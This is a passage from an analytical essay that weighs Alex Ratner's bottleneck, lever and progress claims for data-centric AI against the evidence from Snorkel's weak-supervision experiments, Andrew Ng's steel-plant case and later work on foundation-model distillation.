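# Alex Ratner's case for data-centric AI and the objections to it

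## Labels as the bottleneck: the argument at Stanford, 2015 to 2020

Data-centric AI is an approach to machine learning in which developers keep the model mostly fixed and work on the data it learns from. In model-centric AI, they keep the dataset fixed and change the model. Alex Ratner, co-founder and chief executive of Snorkel AI, is one of the main advocates of the data-centric approach. He developed his version as a doctoral student at Stanford University under the computer scientist Christopher Ré, some years before the AI researcher Andrew Ng popularized the term with a 2021 campaign.

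Ratner's argument combines three claims that need different evidence. The bottleneck claim is that preparing training data is what delays or blocks most machine learning projects. The lever claim is that a team that can already obtain a strong model gains more from an hour spent on data than from an hour spent on the model. The much broader progress claim is that better data, more than better model design, drives the advance of the whole field. Someone could accept the bottleneck claim and reject the progress claim, and the Stanford work supports some of the three claims much better than others.

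### Why a modeling lab took up labeling

The argument concerns supervised learning, in which a team collects examples, attaches the right answer, or label, to each, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. An email's label might be "spam" or "not spam", and an X-ray's might be "normal" or "abnormal". A model trained on labeled emails can then classify emails that nobody has labeled. A model's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections, set before training.

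Older systems for text and images relied on engineers to pick out features by hand, such as jagged edges or bright blobs in a chest X-ray. Deep neural networks, which have many layers and learn from raw pixels or words, removed much of that work but needed far more labeled examples. Ratner explained this tradeoff in a 2020 podcast interview, Eye on AI's *Alex Ratner on Programmatic Data Labeling For Machine Learning*. A simple classifier with 100 hand-picked features has 100 parameters to set, and such models stopped improving after some thousands of examples. A deep network may have a hundred million parameters, and on a hard text or image problem it can keep improving with hundreds of thousands of examples or more. He said that five or ten years earlier, data science teams would most often have named features as their main holdup, but by 2020 they were more likely to be waiting for another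 team to label data or fix labels.

Ratner arrived at Stanford in 2014 planning to study modeling techniques and algorithms, according to Greylock's *How Snorkel’s Obsession with Data Fuels Its Success in Enterprise AI*. People from elsewhere on campus then began asking for help with labeling data, not for new algorithms. Genomics researchers were struggling to label thousands of patient records, and radiologists wanted labeled images so that a model could triage cases for short-staffed hospitals. The group ignored the requests at first, Ratner recalled, because people in AI saw labeling as "an upstream janitorial task". In the summer of 2015 Ré suggested that Ratner look into it anyway, as an "afternoon project".

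Ratner's remark at Greylock, an investor in Snorkel AI, that data problems blocked real-world AI "90% of the time" was an impression rather than a count. The visitors were also a particular sample. Hospitals have plenty of raw data and expertise but few usable labels, so a lab that listens to them will hear about a shortage of labels.

Still, the complaint had merit. Unlike cats and dogs, which anyone can label, the data the group cared about was private, could be read only by experts, and had categories that kept changing. Ratner, Varma and colleagues (2019), in *Weak Supervision*, give the small example of a company that has sorted its reviews into positive and negative, then decides to add a neutral category, so somebody has to go through the reviews again. A similar change caused more work at Google, where a team widened a product category to include accessories and parts. The team had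 to relabel or discard every example that annotators had marked as outside the category. Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Snorkel DryBell*, found that even reusing the old positive labels slightly lowered the new classifier's score.

### How data programming works

The lab's answer was to have experts write down their rules of thumb and let software use them to label the data. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) called each rule a labeling function, a short program that either labels an example or abstains. A labeling function may be wrong, and it may contradict others. A lawyer who knows that the word "employment" in a title usually marks an employment contract can write that rule in one line of code. With hand labels, she would have to label document after document until the model picked up the pattern. Training on cheap, noisy labels like these is called weak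 supervision. The lab did not invent it, since crowd workers and keyword rules had supplied such labels for years.

The procedure first runs the functions over a large set of unlabeled examples to produce a table of votes, with a row for each example and a column for each function. A statistical model, called the label model, then estimates how reliable each function is and merges each row into a single label with a probability attached. Finally, an ordinary machine learning model trains on those probabilistic labels.

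Suppose three functions label emails as spam or not spam, half of all email is spam, and the functions' errors are independent. They are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. On one email, the 90% function votes spam and the other two vote not spam. A majority vote gives "not spam", but the label model weights each vote by the function's accuracy. The 90% function is nine times as likely to vote spam on a spam email as on a legitimate one (0.9/0.1), so its vote multiplies the odds of spam by 9. The other two votes divide the odds by 0.7/0.3 (about 2.33) and 0.6/0.4 (1.5), which multiply to 3.5. The odds are therefore 9 to 3.5 in favor of spam, a probability of 9/12.5 = 0.72.

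The software keeps the 0.72 instead of rounding it up to "spam". During training, it computes 72% of the penalty for a wrong answer on this email as if the email were spam and 28% as if it were not. An email affects the model more when the functions agree on it than when they disagree.

The labels from the label model are used to train a further model, mainly because rules cover only the cases their writers thought of. *Snorkel* (2017), which presented the method as a software package, describes a task of finding sentences in which a chemical causes a disease. One sentence reported a muscle disorder that appeared after a patient received magnesium, and all 33 labeling functions abstained on it. A neural network trained on the other sentences classified it correctly. The final model can also work from inputs that the rules cannot process. For example, a radiologist can write rules about the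 words in a report, and the resulting labels can train a model that takes only the image as input.

### Finding accuracies without answers

The worked example took the accuracies 90%, 70% and 60% as given. In practice nobody knows them, because measuring them directly would require the missing labels. The 2016 paper estimated them by maximum likelihood, searching for the accuracies that make the observed pattern of votes most probable. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), from the same lab but without Ratner, gives a shortcut that can be worked out by hand and shows why accuracies can be estimated without labels.

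Votes and true labels are +1 for spam and −1 for not spam. For a function with accuracy p, the average of its vote times the true label is a = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect function. The product of two functions' votes on the same email is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree, so anyone can compute it without knowing the true label. If the two functions err independently, the average of that product over many emails equals a1 × a2. This is because multiplying each function's vote by the true label doesn't change the product of the two votes, since the label squared is always 1.

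With three functions there are three pairs, hence three equations for three unknowns. Say the average products come out at 0.32 for functions 1 and 2, 0.16 for functions 1 and 3, and 0.08 for functions 2 and 3. Then

a1 = √(0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08) = √0.64 = 0.8,

which is an accuracy of 90%. The same step gives 0.4 and 0.2 for the others, or 70% and 60%. Fu and colleagues repeated the calculation over many triplets and averaged the results. On simpler tasks their program learned the parameters 170 times faster on average than earlier methods.

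The trick depends on three assumptions. The functions must do better than chance overall, because three functions that were wrong 90%, 70% and 60% of the time would produce the same products as three that were right that often. Each function must be about as accurate on spam as on legitimate mail, which rules out one that catches nearly all spam but also flags a third of legitimate mail. The functions' errors must also be independent of one another, given the true label.

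That last assumption is the fragile one. If a fourth function that copies the weak third one is added to the example above, the two copies always agree, so their average product is 1, and each has an average product of 0.16 with the first function. The formula now gives each copy a perfect score of √(1 × 0.16 / 0.16) = 1. It gives the first function, the best in the set, √(0.16 × 0.16 / 1) = 0.16, or 58% accuracy, which is little better than chance. *Snorkel* gives a more extreme example, with five identical functions that are right half the time and five independent ones that are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes independence rates the identical functions at 100% accuracy and the independent ones at 50%.

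The lab knew that people write near-duplicate functions, such as several variants of the same text pattern. The 2016 version let users declare which functions depended on each other, and by 2017 the software could estimate the correlations from the votes. When the team pooled 125 functions by different authors for one task, modeling the correlations brought the score to 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best single author's set. Modeling correlations therefore helps to a point, but it adds computing time and requires someone to choose a threshold.

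Much of the statistics was old. Ratner and colleagues acknowledged in the 2016 paper that their simplest model is equivalent to one used for crowdsourcing, which goes back to a 1979 paper by A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene on estimating observers' error rates. They applied it to programs, with a handful of functions each covering much of the data, and extended it to handle dependencies among the functions. They also proved a result that gave the method much of its appeal: under certain conditions, adding unlabeled examples shrinks the final model's error at the same rate as adding hand-labeled ones does in ordinary supervised learning. An expert can therefore write a fixed number of rules and improve the model by adding raw data. But one of the conditions is severe. Once the functions' votes are known, nothing else the model sees in the example may carry information about the right answer, and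 a few keyword rules will rarely satisfy this. The proof makes the experimental results plausible but can't replace the experiments.

### What the experiments measured

The 2016 tests involved extracting relations from text, such as which genetic mutation causes which trait. The group and its collaborators already had systems for three such tasks, each built as an ordered list of rules in which the first rule to fire decided the label. Feeding the same rules to a label model raised the final F1 score by 2.34 points on average. F1 combines precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds), and a perfect score is 100. On the news task, which came from a 2014 competition, the new score of 37.02 would have won. The gain was modest but consistent, and it measured the difference between two ways of merging rules. The only comparison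 with hand labels came from a hackathon, where a few bioinformatics researchers built a disease tagger in under eight hours and came within 10 points of a conventionally supervised system.

*Snorkel* made a proper comparison with hand labels. The table shows how the same final model scored after training on a plain average of the rules' votes, on the label model's output, and on hand labels. The X-ray scores are AUC, the chance (as a percentage) that the model ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one.

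| Task in *Snorkel* | Plain average of votes | Label model | Hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals that cause diseases (F1) | 42.0 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Spouses in news articles (F1) | 52.8 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Abnormal chest X-rays (AUC) | 67.0 | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Sentiment of tweets about weather (% correct) | 62.5 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Hand labels won three comparisons and tied one, but many teams would accept the somewhat lower scores to skip weeks or months of labeling. The statistical modeling contributed between 1.4 and 5 points on these tasks. Training a neural network, the last stage, raised F1 from 33.8 for the label model alone to 54.1 on a chemistry task for the US Food and Drug Administration, but lowered it from 57.4 to 54.2 on the spouse task.

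The same paper tested whether writing labeling functions produces better models than labeling by hand for the same amount of time. Fifteen biomedical researchers attended a workshop, and 14 of them wrote functions for the spouse task during a seven-hour day that included lessons and 2.5 hours of writing time. There was no control group, so the team divided crowd workers' labels into sets of about 2,500, each representing seven hours of work at ten seconds per label. The participants' models averaged 30.4 F1, compared with 20.9 for models trained on the hand-labeled sets. The journal version, *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019), reported this as a 45.5% improvement.

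The percentage makes the results look more uniform than they were. Individual scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, and eight of the 14 participants matched or beat the hand-labeled models. The simulated labelers did have an advantage, because they lost no time to instruction. But only about 8% of the candidate pairs were really spouses, so seven hours of labeling yielded roughly 200 positive examples. Rules that search for positives probably have an advantage there that they would lack on a balanced task. Recognizing a married couple in a news story also takes no special expertise, so it is an odd test of a method for capturing what experts know.

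Google was a harder test because its baselines had taken person-decades to develop. For *Snorkel DryBell*, one developer wrote ten labeling functions to detect a topic and ran them over 684,000 unlabeled items. The resulting classifier performed as well as one trained on about 80,000 hand labels, but fell 4.6 F1 points short of one trained on 175,000. For a product category that included accessories, eight functions run over 6.5 million items produced a classifier that matched one trained on about 12,000 hand labels and fell 5.1 points short of one trained on 50,000.

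Bach and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what mattered. Using the label model's weights instead of weighting every function equally made a fairly small difference, improving the final classifier by 4.8% on average. Access to resources that Google already owned, such as its topic models and its database of facts about the world, mattered far more. With only simple pattern rules left, the classifiers did worse than ones trained directly on the hand-labeled development sets of 11,000 and 14,000 examples that the developers had for tuning. Weak supervision at Google was to a large extent a way of reusing earlier models, many of which were presumably built with labeled data.

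The best results came from medicine, where the requests had started. In *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2019) had clinicians write rules about text reports in order to train models on X-rays, head scans and recordings of brain activity. The clinicians wrote an average of 14 rules per task, each about six lines of code, in a day or less. Averaged over four tasks, the models beat ones trained on physician-months of hand labels by 8.50 points of AUC and came within 3.75 points of ones trained on physician-years. For the head scans, a single radiology fellow wrote seven rules with several hours of help from a computer science student. This large saving in time depends on a doctor having already looked at each scan and written down what it shows, so that the rules can recover that judgment from the text.

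This evidence strongly supports the bottleneck claim. Where experts are scarce and some other source of signal exists, hours of rule-writing can replace months of labeling with only a small loss of accuracy. The evidence for the lever claim is much weaker. The experiments compared ways of making training data while keeping the final model the same, and nobody gave a second team the same hours to improve the model.

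### The bet that models would become commodities

The lab based the lever claim on an observation about the market for models. Fu and Orr (2020), in *Software 2.0 and Data Programming*, recalled that when the work began, everyone else was trying to build better models, while the lab bet that much of the modeling machinery would become a commodity. Engineers would then spend their time on what went into the model. The 2018 Google paper likewise said that as standard architectures become commodities, the way a team supervises its model becomes "the key differentiator".

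Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, also made this argument in his November 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. He described a new kind of programming in which people no longer write the instructions themselves. Instead, the dataset specifies the desired behavior, the architecture supplies a rough skeleton, and training compiles the two into a working program. Because architectures and training systems were increasingly standard, he argued, most of the remaining "software development" was collecting and cleaning labeled data. Karpathy visited the lab, which adopted the name "Software 2.0" because it thought it was much better than "data programming".

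Ratner made his own version of the argument in *Snorkel*, the slides for a July 2019 talk at the University of Washington (Ratner, 2019). He wrote that state-of-the-art models and hardware "are commodities" and that training data is not. His evidence was the chest X-ray project, in which creating the training set took eight months and developing the model took two or three days. The choice of model moved the score by about 1 point, the size of the training set by about 9, and the quality of its labels by about 8. These results are the closest the Stanford work comes to testing the lever claim, and they are suggestive, but they depend on how much each factor varies. Swapping one mature image network for another is a small change, whereas training sets can easily differ in size by a factor of ten. Gaining 9 points in eight months is also arguably a worse return per hour than gaining 1 point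 in three days, until something like labeling functions shortens the eight months.

By July 2020, Snorkel AI had launched publicly with $15 million from investors. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Spin-Out Snorkel AI Solves a Major Data Problem* (2020) reports the funding and quotes Ratner's caution that "No technology works everywhere."

This argument depends heavily on the word "commodity", which means something everyone can get at about the same quality. If every team can download the same network, the network can't explain why one team does better than another. That is a decent reason to believe the lever claim but not the progress claim, since somebody had to invent the network and the whole field may have advanced because of it. According to Ratner's slides, for example, his team set a record on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, by reworking the training data, but the model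 they used was BERT-Large, which Google had released less than a year before.

Ré did make the larger claim. Looking back in June 2021 in *The Road to Software 2.0 or Data-Centric AI*, from his Stanford group, Hazy Research, he wrote that new models after 2017 had run into diminishing returns. He credited augmentation with about ten points of benchmark accuracy, while better models were "squeaking out a few tenths". Augmentation means training on altered copies of existing examples, such as a photograph of a cat rotated by a few degrees, which still shows a cat.

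This is a retrospective estimate by an interested party, who called his own account biased, and no controlled experiment supports it. The attribution also varies, since the more formal version that the Stanford AI Lab published credits the ten points to augmentation, weak supervision and other data work together. Ratner's 2019 slides give a more specific figure, an average gain of 13.4 points from augmentation across the ten best models on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images. But that figure is the total contribution of augmentation, while the few tenths are the difference between one good model and the next. A fair comparison would also measure how many points are lost when a decade of architectural improvements is removed. Augmentation also reuses existing labels, so even if the ten-point estimate is right, it is weak evidence that labeling was the obstacle.

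## The argument gets a name: Ratner and Andrew Ng, 2021 to 2022

By June 2021, when Ré published that estimate, the approach had become known as "data-centric AI". His lab, Hazy Research, had earlier tried "Software 2.0" and the slogan "Training data is the new new oil". In the June post, the lab joked that professionals started using the new name after Snorkel got venture funding, and that Andrew Ng then found it "not-totally-embarrassing" and gave a talk about it. In *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng*, Ng (2021) said instead that the term "didn't exist on the internet in its present form" before his own talk that March, and he counted Snorkel AI among the companies that had since embraced the movement. The lab has the better claim to the idea, because its members had been giving talks about models as commodities since about 2016. It is unclear who used the name first, and Ng's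 qualifier "in its present form" means both accounts could be true.

### Ng's campaign

Ng runs Landing AI, which makes visual inspection software for manufacturers, and founded the online school DeepLearning.AI. He launched his campaign with an online talk on March 24, 2021. In a letter the same day, *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, he described an AI system as code plus data, and counted the model as code. Researchers had spent decades holding benchmark datasets fixed while they improved the code. He argued that many teams, especially those with fewer than 10,000 examples, would make faster progress by holding the code fixed and improving the data.

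His main evidence came from a steel plant that wanted software to find 39 types of defect in photographs of steel sheets. The existing system was 76.2% accurate, according to HackerNoon's *Perks of having data centric AI in the corporate world*, and the plant wanted 90%. Several teams spent months trying other architectures and settings but did not improve it. A Landing AI engineer then worked on the data for about two weeks and got accuracy above 90%. 1Cademy's *Comparison of Improvements to Code and to Data* (2021) reports a gain of 16.9 points.

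Ng blamed inconsistent labels. About 30 of the plant's roughly 10,000 images showed specks of lubricant, and two labelers had drawn boxes around the specks differently. Either method was reasonable, but mixing them made the model less accurate, so the engineer asked for a single convention. That fix can't explain the whole gain, because specks were only one of 39 defect types. Even if the plant averaged its accuracy over the types, perfect accuracy on specks would directly add at most 100/39, or about 2.6 points. The engineer presumably found many other inconsistencies.

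Still, the steel plant project included a comparison that the Stanford experiments lacked. Some people tried to improve the model while others worked on the data, and the second group did far better. That favors the lever claim, but it is a single case, told by the head of the company whose tools were used. The modelers also had to train on contradictory labels, which limited what any architecture could achieve. Ng said that data work had also beaten model work by a wide margin on a solar panel project, and he mentioned a third project, on surface inspection, but he gave no figures for either.

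He also gave a theoretical reason to care about consistency when examples are scarce. Suppose labelers inspecting pills for scratches have no agreed threshold, so a 3 mm scratch sometimes counts as a defect and sometimes doesn't. If they agree that anything over 2.5 mm is a defect, the labels follow a fixed rule. In some cases, learning theory then predicts that a model's error will shrink in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. With inconsistent labels, the error may shrink only in proportion to 1/√m. At these rates, cutting the error to a tenth takes 10 times as many examples with consistent labels and 100 times as many with inconsistent ones. A factory with 50 pictures of a defect can't easily find 5,000, but it can make the labels on those 50 consistent. However, the faster rate assumes that the model's architecture can represent the rule.

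In June 2021 Ng opened a competition that reversed the usual benchmark by fixing the model and letting entrants change only the data. They started with a set of handwritten Roman numerals and could submit at most 10,000 images, as Bescond explains in *How I Won the First Data-centric AI Competition*. According to Ng's letter *Congrats to the Data-Centric Competition Winners!*, 489 individuals and teams submitted 2,458 datasets. The baseline was 64.4%, and the winners for best performance scored between 86.0% and 86.4%, so data work raised the score by about 22 points with that model. Because the rules didn't let anyone improve the model on the original data, the competition doesn't show whether the same hours of work on the model would have raised the score more.

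### Ratner's three principles

Ratner set out his own version in September 2021, at Snorkel AI's Future of Data-Centric AI event. In *The Principles of Data-Centric AI Development*, he said that a team doing data-centric development spends "relatively more" of its time labeling, managing, slicing, augmenting and curating data, while the model stays "relatively more fixed". (Slicing means picking out a subset of the data, such as one type of patient, to work on separately.) This defines data-centric development by how people spend their time, but sets no threshold.

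His first principle is that AI development increasingly centers on training data. Five years earlier, he said, almost every team had concentrated on choosing features and designing architectures and training algorithms. Since then, a shrinking number of deep networks had come to handle a growing number of tasks. These networks were easy to download but hard to modify, so the data was what a team could practically change.

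The second principle is that data work has to be programmatic, meaning people should do it by writing code such as labeling functions. Ratner added auditing to the lab's usual objections to hand labeling. It is very hard to check hundreds of millions of hand labels for bias, or to trace a model's mistake back to the labels that caused it, while rules are easier to read and correct.

The third principle is that subject-matter experts must take part throughout. A doctor or lawyer who works alongside the engineers can state what she knows directly, so the model doesn't have to infer it from examples. The team can also reuse knowledge the organization has already recorded in databases and old rules. Ratner called expert involvement "the only real way" to make models effective, safe and ethical.

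The second and third principles don't follow from the first. A team could agree that data matters most and then carefully label 50 photographs by hand, which is roughly what Ng recommended.

Ratner also moved freely between the three claims. He made the bottleneck claim when he called data "the key bottleneck that constrains progress" and said that preparing it can take several person-years. He made the lever claim when he said that "the highest leverage point for improvements is the data". He made the progress claim when he said that most progress on leading benchmarks came from "finding creative ways to collect more data", augment it and transform it. The published transcript supports this last claim by citing "the most recent literature in the field", but the footnote leads to Snorkel AI's own list of research papers, which is a poor sample for judging what drives the whole field.

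### The chest X-ray example

Ratner had better evidence for his claim that data was a bigger lever than the model. It came from the Stanford project on chest X-ray triage in his 2019 slides, and the figures he gave were close to the earlier ones. Switching between state-of-the-art models usually made a difference of less than a point, while the quality of the labels made a difference of eight or nine. Labeling by hand took eight to fourteen person-months.

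Ratner cites the study by Dunnmon and colleagues for this, but it supports only part of the claim. They used one fixed network per task so that only the labels would vary, so the comparison between models must come from other work. Ré described the same project at the same event and gave a larger figure, saying that the choice of model makes a difference of two or three points (Snorkel AI, *Snorkel’s Journey to Data-Centric AI, with Chris Ré*, 2021).

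The eight or nine points are also hard to find in the study. On chest X-rays, the best way of turning the doctors' rules into labels beat the simplest by about 4 points. The closest match is the average gain of 8.50 points that Dunnmon and colleagues reported across all four medical tasks in the 2019 preprint. But that figure compares rule-based labels for the whole dataset with hand labels for a tenth of it, so it reflects the quantity of labels as well as their quality. The journal version puts the same gain at 10.25 points. The study Ratner cites doesn't establish his number, though it is plausible, because the X-ray test in the 2017 *Snorkel* paper had a 9.2-point gap between its best and worst labels.

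The labeling time looks like an estimate. Dunnmon and colleagues took typical reading times from other studies, such as 1 minute 38 seconds per chest X-ray, and multiplied them by the number of scans. For 50,000 X-rays this comes to about 1,360 hours, or eight and a half months at 160 hours a month. Radiologists had recorded the actual training labels when they first interpreted each image, so the study offers no direct evidence of how long labeling delayed anyone. The task may not have needed 50,000 labels. An earlier Stanford study of the same task got accurate results from 20,000, according to Health Imaging's *Stanford researchers find more data isn’t better when training AI*. At the same reading speed, those would take less than three and a half months.

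Other researchers' results support the point about models. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* compared seven networks on a public collection of chest X-rays and found no significant differences among five of them. AlexNet, a 2012 network, scored lowest, but even its AUC was above 0.96 (96 on the percentage scale used for the other X-ray scores).

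For this one task, the lever claim holds up well. A team that had already downloaded a strong network had little to gain from trying another, and several points to gain from better labels. But the example can't show that architecture matters little in general, because every network compared was already a strong one that benefited from earlier architecture research. All seven were convolutional networks, a design made for images, and they did better when they started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Dunnmon and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, writing that they assumed a good architecture already existed for each kind of scan and that other kinds might need extra work.

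### A few clean labels or many noisy ones

Ng also spoke at Snorkel AI's event, where his advice was almost the opposite of Ratner's. In his slides, *The Data-centric AI Approach*, he recommended tossing out noisy examples and warned that more data is not always better. Ratner's method was to produce noisy labels in bulk and use a statistical model to correct for the noise.

Ratner and Ng also handled disagreement differently. Ng said the point of having two labelers is to find where they disagree and rewrite the instructions until they agree. He did not want to settle disagreements by majority vote. Snorkel's label model is a refined form of voting that uses disagreement among labeling functions to estimate how reliable each one is. Ng was talking about human annotators, though, and wasn't criticizing Snorkel.

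| | Ng | Ratner |
|---|---|---|
| Typical data | Product photographs, sometimes only 50 of a defect | Large private collections of documents, records and scans, mostly unlabeled |
| Main remedy | Make the labels consistent and discard bad images | Write labeling functions and combine their votes |
| Hand labeling | Essential, and worth doing carefully | Too slow for a full training set |
| Audience | Factories and hospitals that each need a custom model | Large organizations whose experts have little time to label |

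Most of the other differences between Ratner and Ng follow from the difference in data. Ratner's method comes with a guarantee that error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabeled examples. This is the slower of Ng's two rates. It is fine for a hospital with half a million reports on file, because running the same rules over 100 times as many reports takes very little extra work, but a factory with 50 photographs has no large stock of unlabeled examples to add. Ng told MIT Sloan that nobody could carry out tens of thousands of projects worth $1 million to $5 million each, because he couldn't hire 10,000 engineers to build 10,000 custom systems. He wanted tools that a factory's own staff could use.

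So Ratner's and Ng's results support each other less than the shared name suggests. The steel plant result supports the lever claim but not the use of labeling functions, and the Stanford experiments don't show that 50 clean images are enough.

### Was any of it new?

Some practitioners doubted that the idea was new. Data Science Central's *Model centric to data centric AI am I missing something* argued that Ng's proposal was hard to distinguish from MLOps, the established practice of deploying and maintaining machine learning systems. A large bank couldn't risk deploying a model without MLOps. The article suggested that the idea might seem new mainly to academics, whose benchmarks hold the data fixed.

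Ré's lab, Hazy Research, conceded most of this. In *What Data‑Centric AI is Not*, Ré and Simran Arora trace training on lower-quality labels back at least to the 1990s and augmentation arguably to Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network in the 1950s. They replied that old techniques can matter more when circumstances change. Deep learning wasn't new in 2014 either, but better hardware and larger datasets had made it far more useful. They argued that circumstances had changed again, because powerful models were widely available and companies had to maintain AI systems for years without any settled engineering practice for managing the data. They had also tried putting expert knowledge into the model, and it "very rarely worked as well" as putting it into the data.

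Ng gave a similar answer in his October talk. He said a few experts had been doing this by intuition, just as a few people once wrote neural networks from scratch in C++ before standard software made it routine. An engineer who noticed inconsistent labels was still relying on skill or luck. In *Unbiggen AI*, an interview with Strickland (2022) for IEEE Spectrum, Ng said the focus had to shift "from big data to good data" in industries without giant datasets, and he defined data-centric AI as a discipline of engineering data systematically. Others were starting to build that discipline. Stanford HAI's *Data-Centric AI* (2022) describes DCBench, a set of hundreds of puzzles from James Zou, Ce Zhang and colleagues, in which people compete at tasks such as cleaning a dataset on a limited budget.

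These replies are adequate, since the bottleneck and lever claims can be true whether or not they are new. The objection is stronger against the account of what came before. Ng's letter quoted the common joke that 80% of machine learning is data cleaning. If that is roughly right, practitioners were never as focused on their models as Ratner's account of "almost every single machine-learning team" implies. Snorkel AI's *Data-centric AI* (2022), a primer on the approach, calls its own description of model-centric work "somewhat caricatured". The fair comparison is between careful data work and the careless kind that most teams already did, and the steel plant is a better example of that difference than of neglected data.

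O'Reilly's *Rebranding Data* is more cynical about new names. It argues that the field moved from "big data" to "data science" to "AI" partly so that customers would forget earlier disappointments. It doesn't discuss data-centric AI, so it is at most a reason for suspicion.

### Was it a real choice?

The other early objection was that nobody has to choose between data and models. Data Science Central complained that the contrast left out other elements, such as features. *Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presented the two approaches as complementary. So did a survey, *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which pointed out that each helps the other. Image-generating models, for example, can produce extra training data. MIT CSAIL's *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, from a course, recommends training a first model, using it to find errors in the dataset, and then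 trying different models on the improved data.

Ratner agreed with the premise, saying in the September talk that this was "not an either/or binary" and that successful AI needs both good models and good data. Ré and Arora likewise wrote that the emphasis shifts back and forth between the two, and that it had shifted toward data because inventing a better model had become harder than improving the data.

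The bottleneck claim is consistent with this concession, since a project can need both a model and labels but be held up only by the labels. The lever claim is also consistent with it, as long as it is only about the next hour of work, because two things can both be necessary while one has much more room for improvement. But whether the lever claim holds then depends on the team's situation, so a team with clean labels and an outdated network should spend that hour on the network.

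The progress claim is harder to defend, because when data and models make each other more useful, there may be no single right way to divide the credit. Suppose an old model scores 60 on old data and 65 on better data, while a new model scores 70 on the old data and 90 on the better data. The better data adds 5 points with the old model and 20 with the new one. The new model adds 10 points on the old data and 25 on the better data. Whichever improvement comes second appears to contribute more. Ré's comparison, which credits data work with ten points and new models with a few tenths, covers the years after 2017, when strong architectures already existed.

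## Pretrained models put the argument to the test, 2022 to early 2025

By 2022 a new kind of model, the foundation model, threatened the bottleneck claim. A developer trains this large model once on broad data, mostly from the web, and other people then adapt it to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could classify a text or answer a question from a written instruction, called a prompt, with a handful of examples or none. If a lawyer can ask such a model whether a document is an employment contract, she doesn't need thousands of labeled contracts or a labeling function.

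### Ratner's reply

Ratner gave two answers at Snorkel AI's 2022 conference, in a talk that the company published in 2023 as *Operationalizing knowledge for data-centric AI*. The first was that foundation models are trained on the public web, while most organizations care about private data that looks nothing like Wikipedia. On such data, he said, the models still need "considerable data labeling and development or prompting". The "or" is a concession, since a team that can adapt a model by prompting may not need a training set.

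His second answer was that large models were slow and expensive to run, so a company should use them to label data for a smaller model. Snorkel AI's *Data-centric Foundation Model Development* (2022), a product announcement that Ratner signed, explains how. A prompt such as "Is this email asking for my password?" becomes one more labeling function. The label model then weighs the foundation model's output against keyword rules, old labels and the outputs of other models.

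In the announcement, the company reported results on LEDGAR, a legal benchmark with 100 categories. It matched a fine-tuned GPT-3 (one trained further on examples of the task) with a model 1,000 times smaller, using less than 1% as many hand labels. It also reported that a large US bank's accuracy in extracting information from contracts rose from 25.5% to 91.5%. These are a vendor's figures, and the bank result includes no comparison with carefully hand-labeled data. The LEDGAR result is also evidence against the bottleneck claim. If foundation models can replace 99% of the hand labels, then better models have made labels much less scarce.

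Ratner also wrote that a visitor to a large bank, government agency or healthcare system would probably find no foundation models in production for critical applications. He published this on November 17, 2022, thirteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Ré's lab had made a broader argument the month before, in Ré and Arora's *Foundation Models are Entering their Data-Centric Era*. They thought value had swung from models back to data once deep learning stabilized, and that open versions of large models suggested the same was happening with foundation models. They expected people to explore an idea by prompting a general model, then train a small specialist model on their own data once they knew what they wanted. They admitted that much of this was conjecture.

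One of their examples, a method called Ask Me Anything, needed no training set. The lab put the same question to an open model through several imperfect prompts and combined the answers statistically, much as Snorkel combines labeling functions. The open model beat OpenAI's model, which was 30 times larger, on a standard set of benchmarks. The approach worked best on tasks that depended more on reasoning than on knowledge, because small models did poorly on questions of fact.

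### Large models as teachers

In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh, Li and colleagues, including Ratner, tested whether a large model can be used to train a small one. In ordinary distillation, a large model labels examples and a small model trains on the labels. Hsieh and colleagues also asked the large model for its reasoning.

Suppose a room measures 11 by 15 feet and its owner already has 16 square feet of carpet. The label for "how much more does she need?" is 149. A small model that sees only such numbers must work out the rule from many examples, whereas the large model's explanation states that area is length times width. The small model learns two tasks, giving the answer and writing the explanation, and training minimizes

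total penalty = penalty on the answer + λ × penalty on the explanation,

where λ sets how much the explanation counts. In use, the small model gives only the answer, so the extra task adds no running cost.

The teacher was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and the students were versions of T5, an older and much smaller model. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a student with 220 million parameters trained on an eighth of the human-labeled examples beat the same model trained the ordinary way on all of them. On the other three benchmarks, it beat ordinary training with 75%, 25% and 20% fewer examples. On one benchmark, a student with 770 million parameters trained on 80% of the labeled data beat PaLM, which is 700 times larger.

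That last comparison favored the student, which was trained on human labels, while PaLM was given only a few examples in its prompt. But an 11-billion-parameter student also beat PaLM without any human labels, which supports Ratner's second answer. The experiments provide little evidence about his first answer, because the benchmarks covered everyday reasoning and arithmetic, not private specialist documents. They are mixed evidence for the lever claim. Richer training data made up for a huge difference in model size, but that data existed only because Google had built PaLM.

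PaLM and T5 are now old models, but the practice has spread. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) described a shift from almost uncurated web pages to synthetic data (generated by a program or model) specialized for the tasks developers want models to do.

### How many clean labels is weak supervision worth?

The strongest technical criticism of weak supervision came from Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*. They noticed that researchers developing methods for learning from noisy labels usually kept a validation set of correctly labeled examples, sometimes thousands of them, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They asked what would happen if a team trained directly on those examples.

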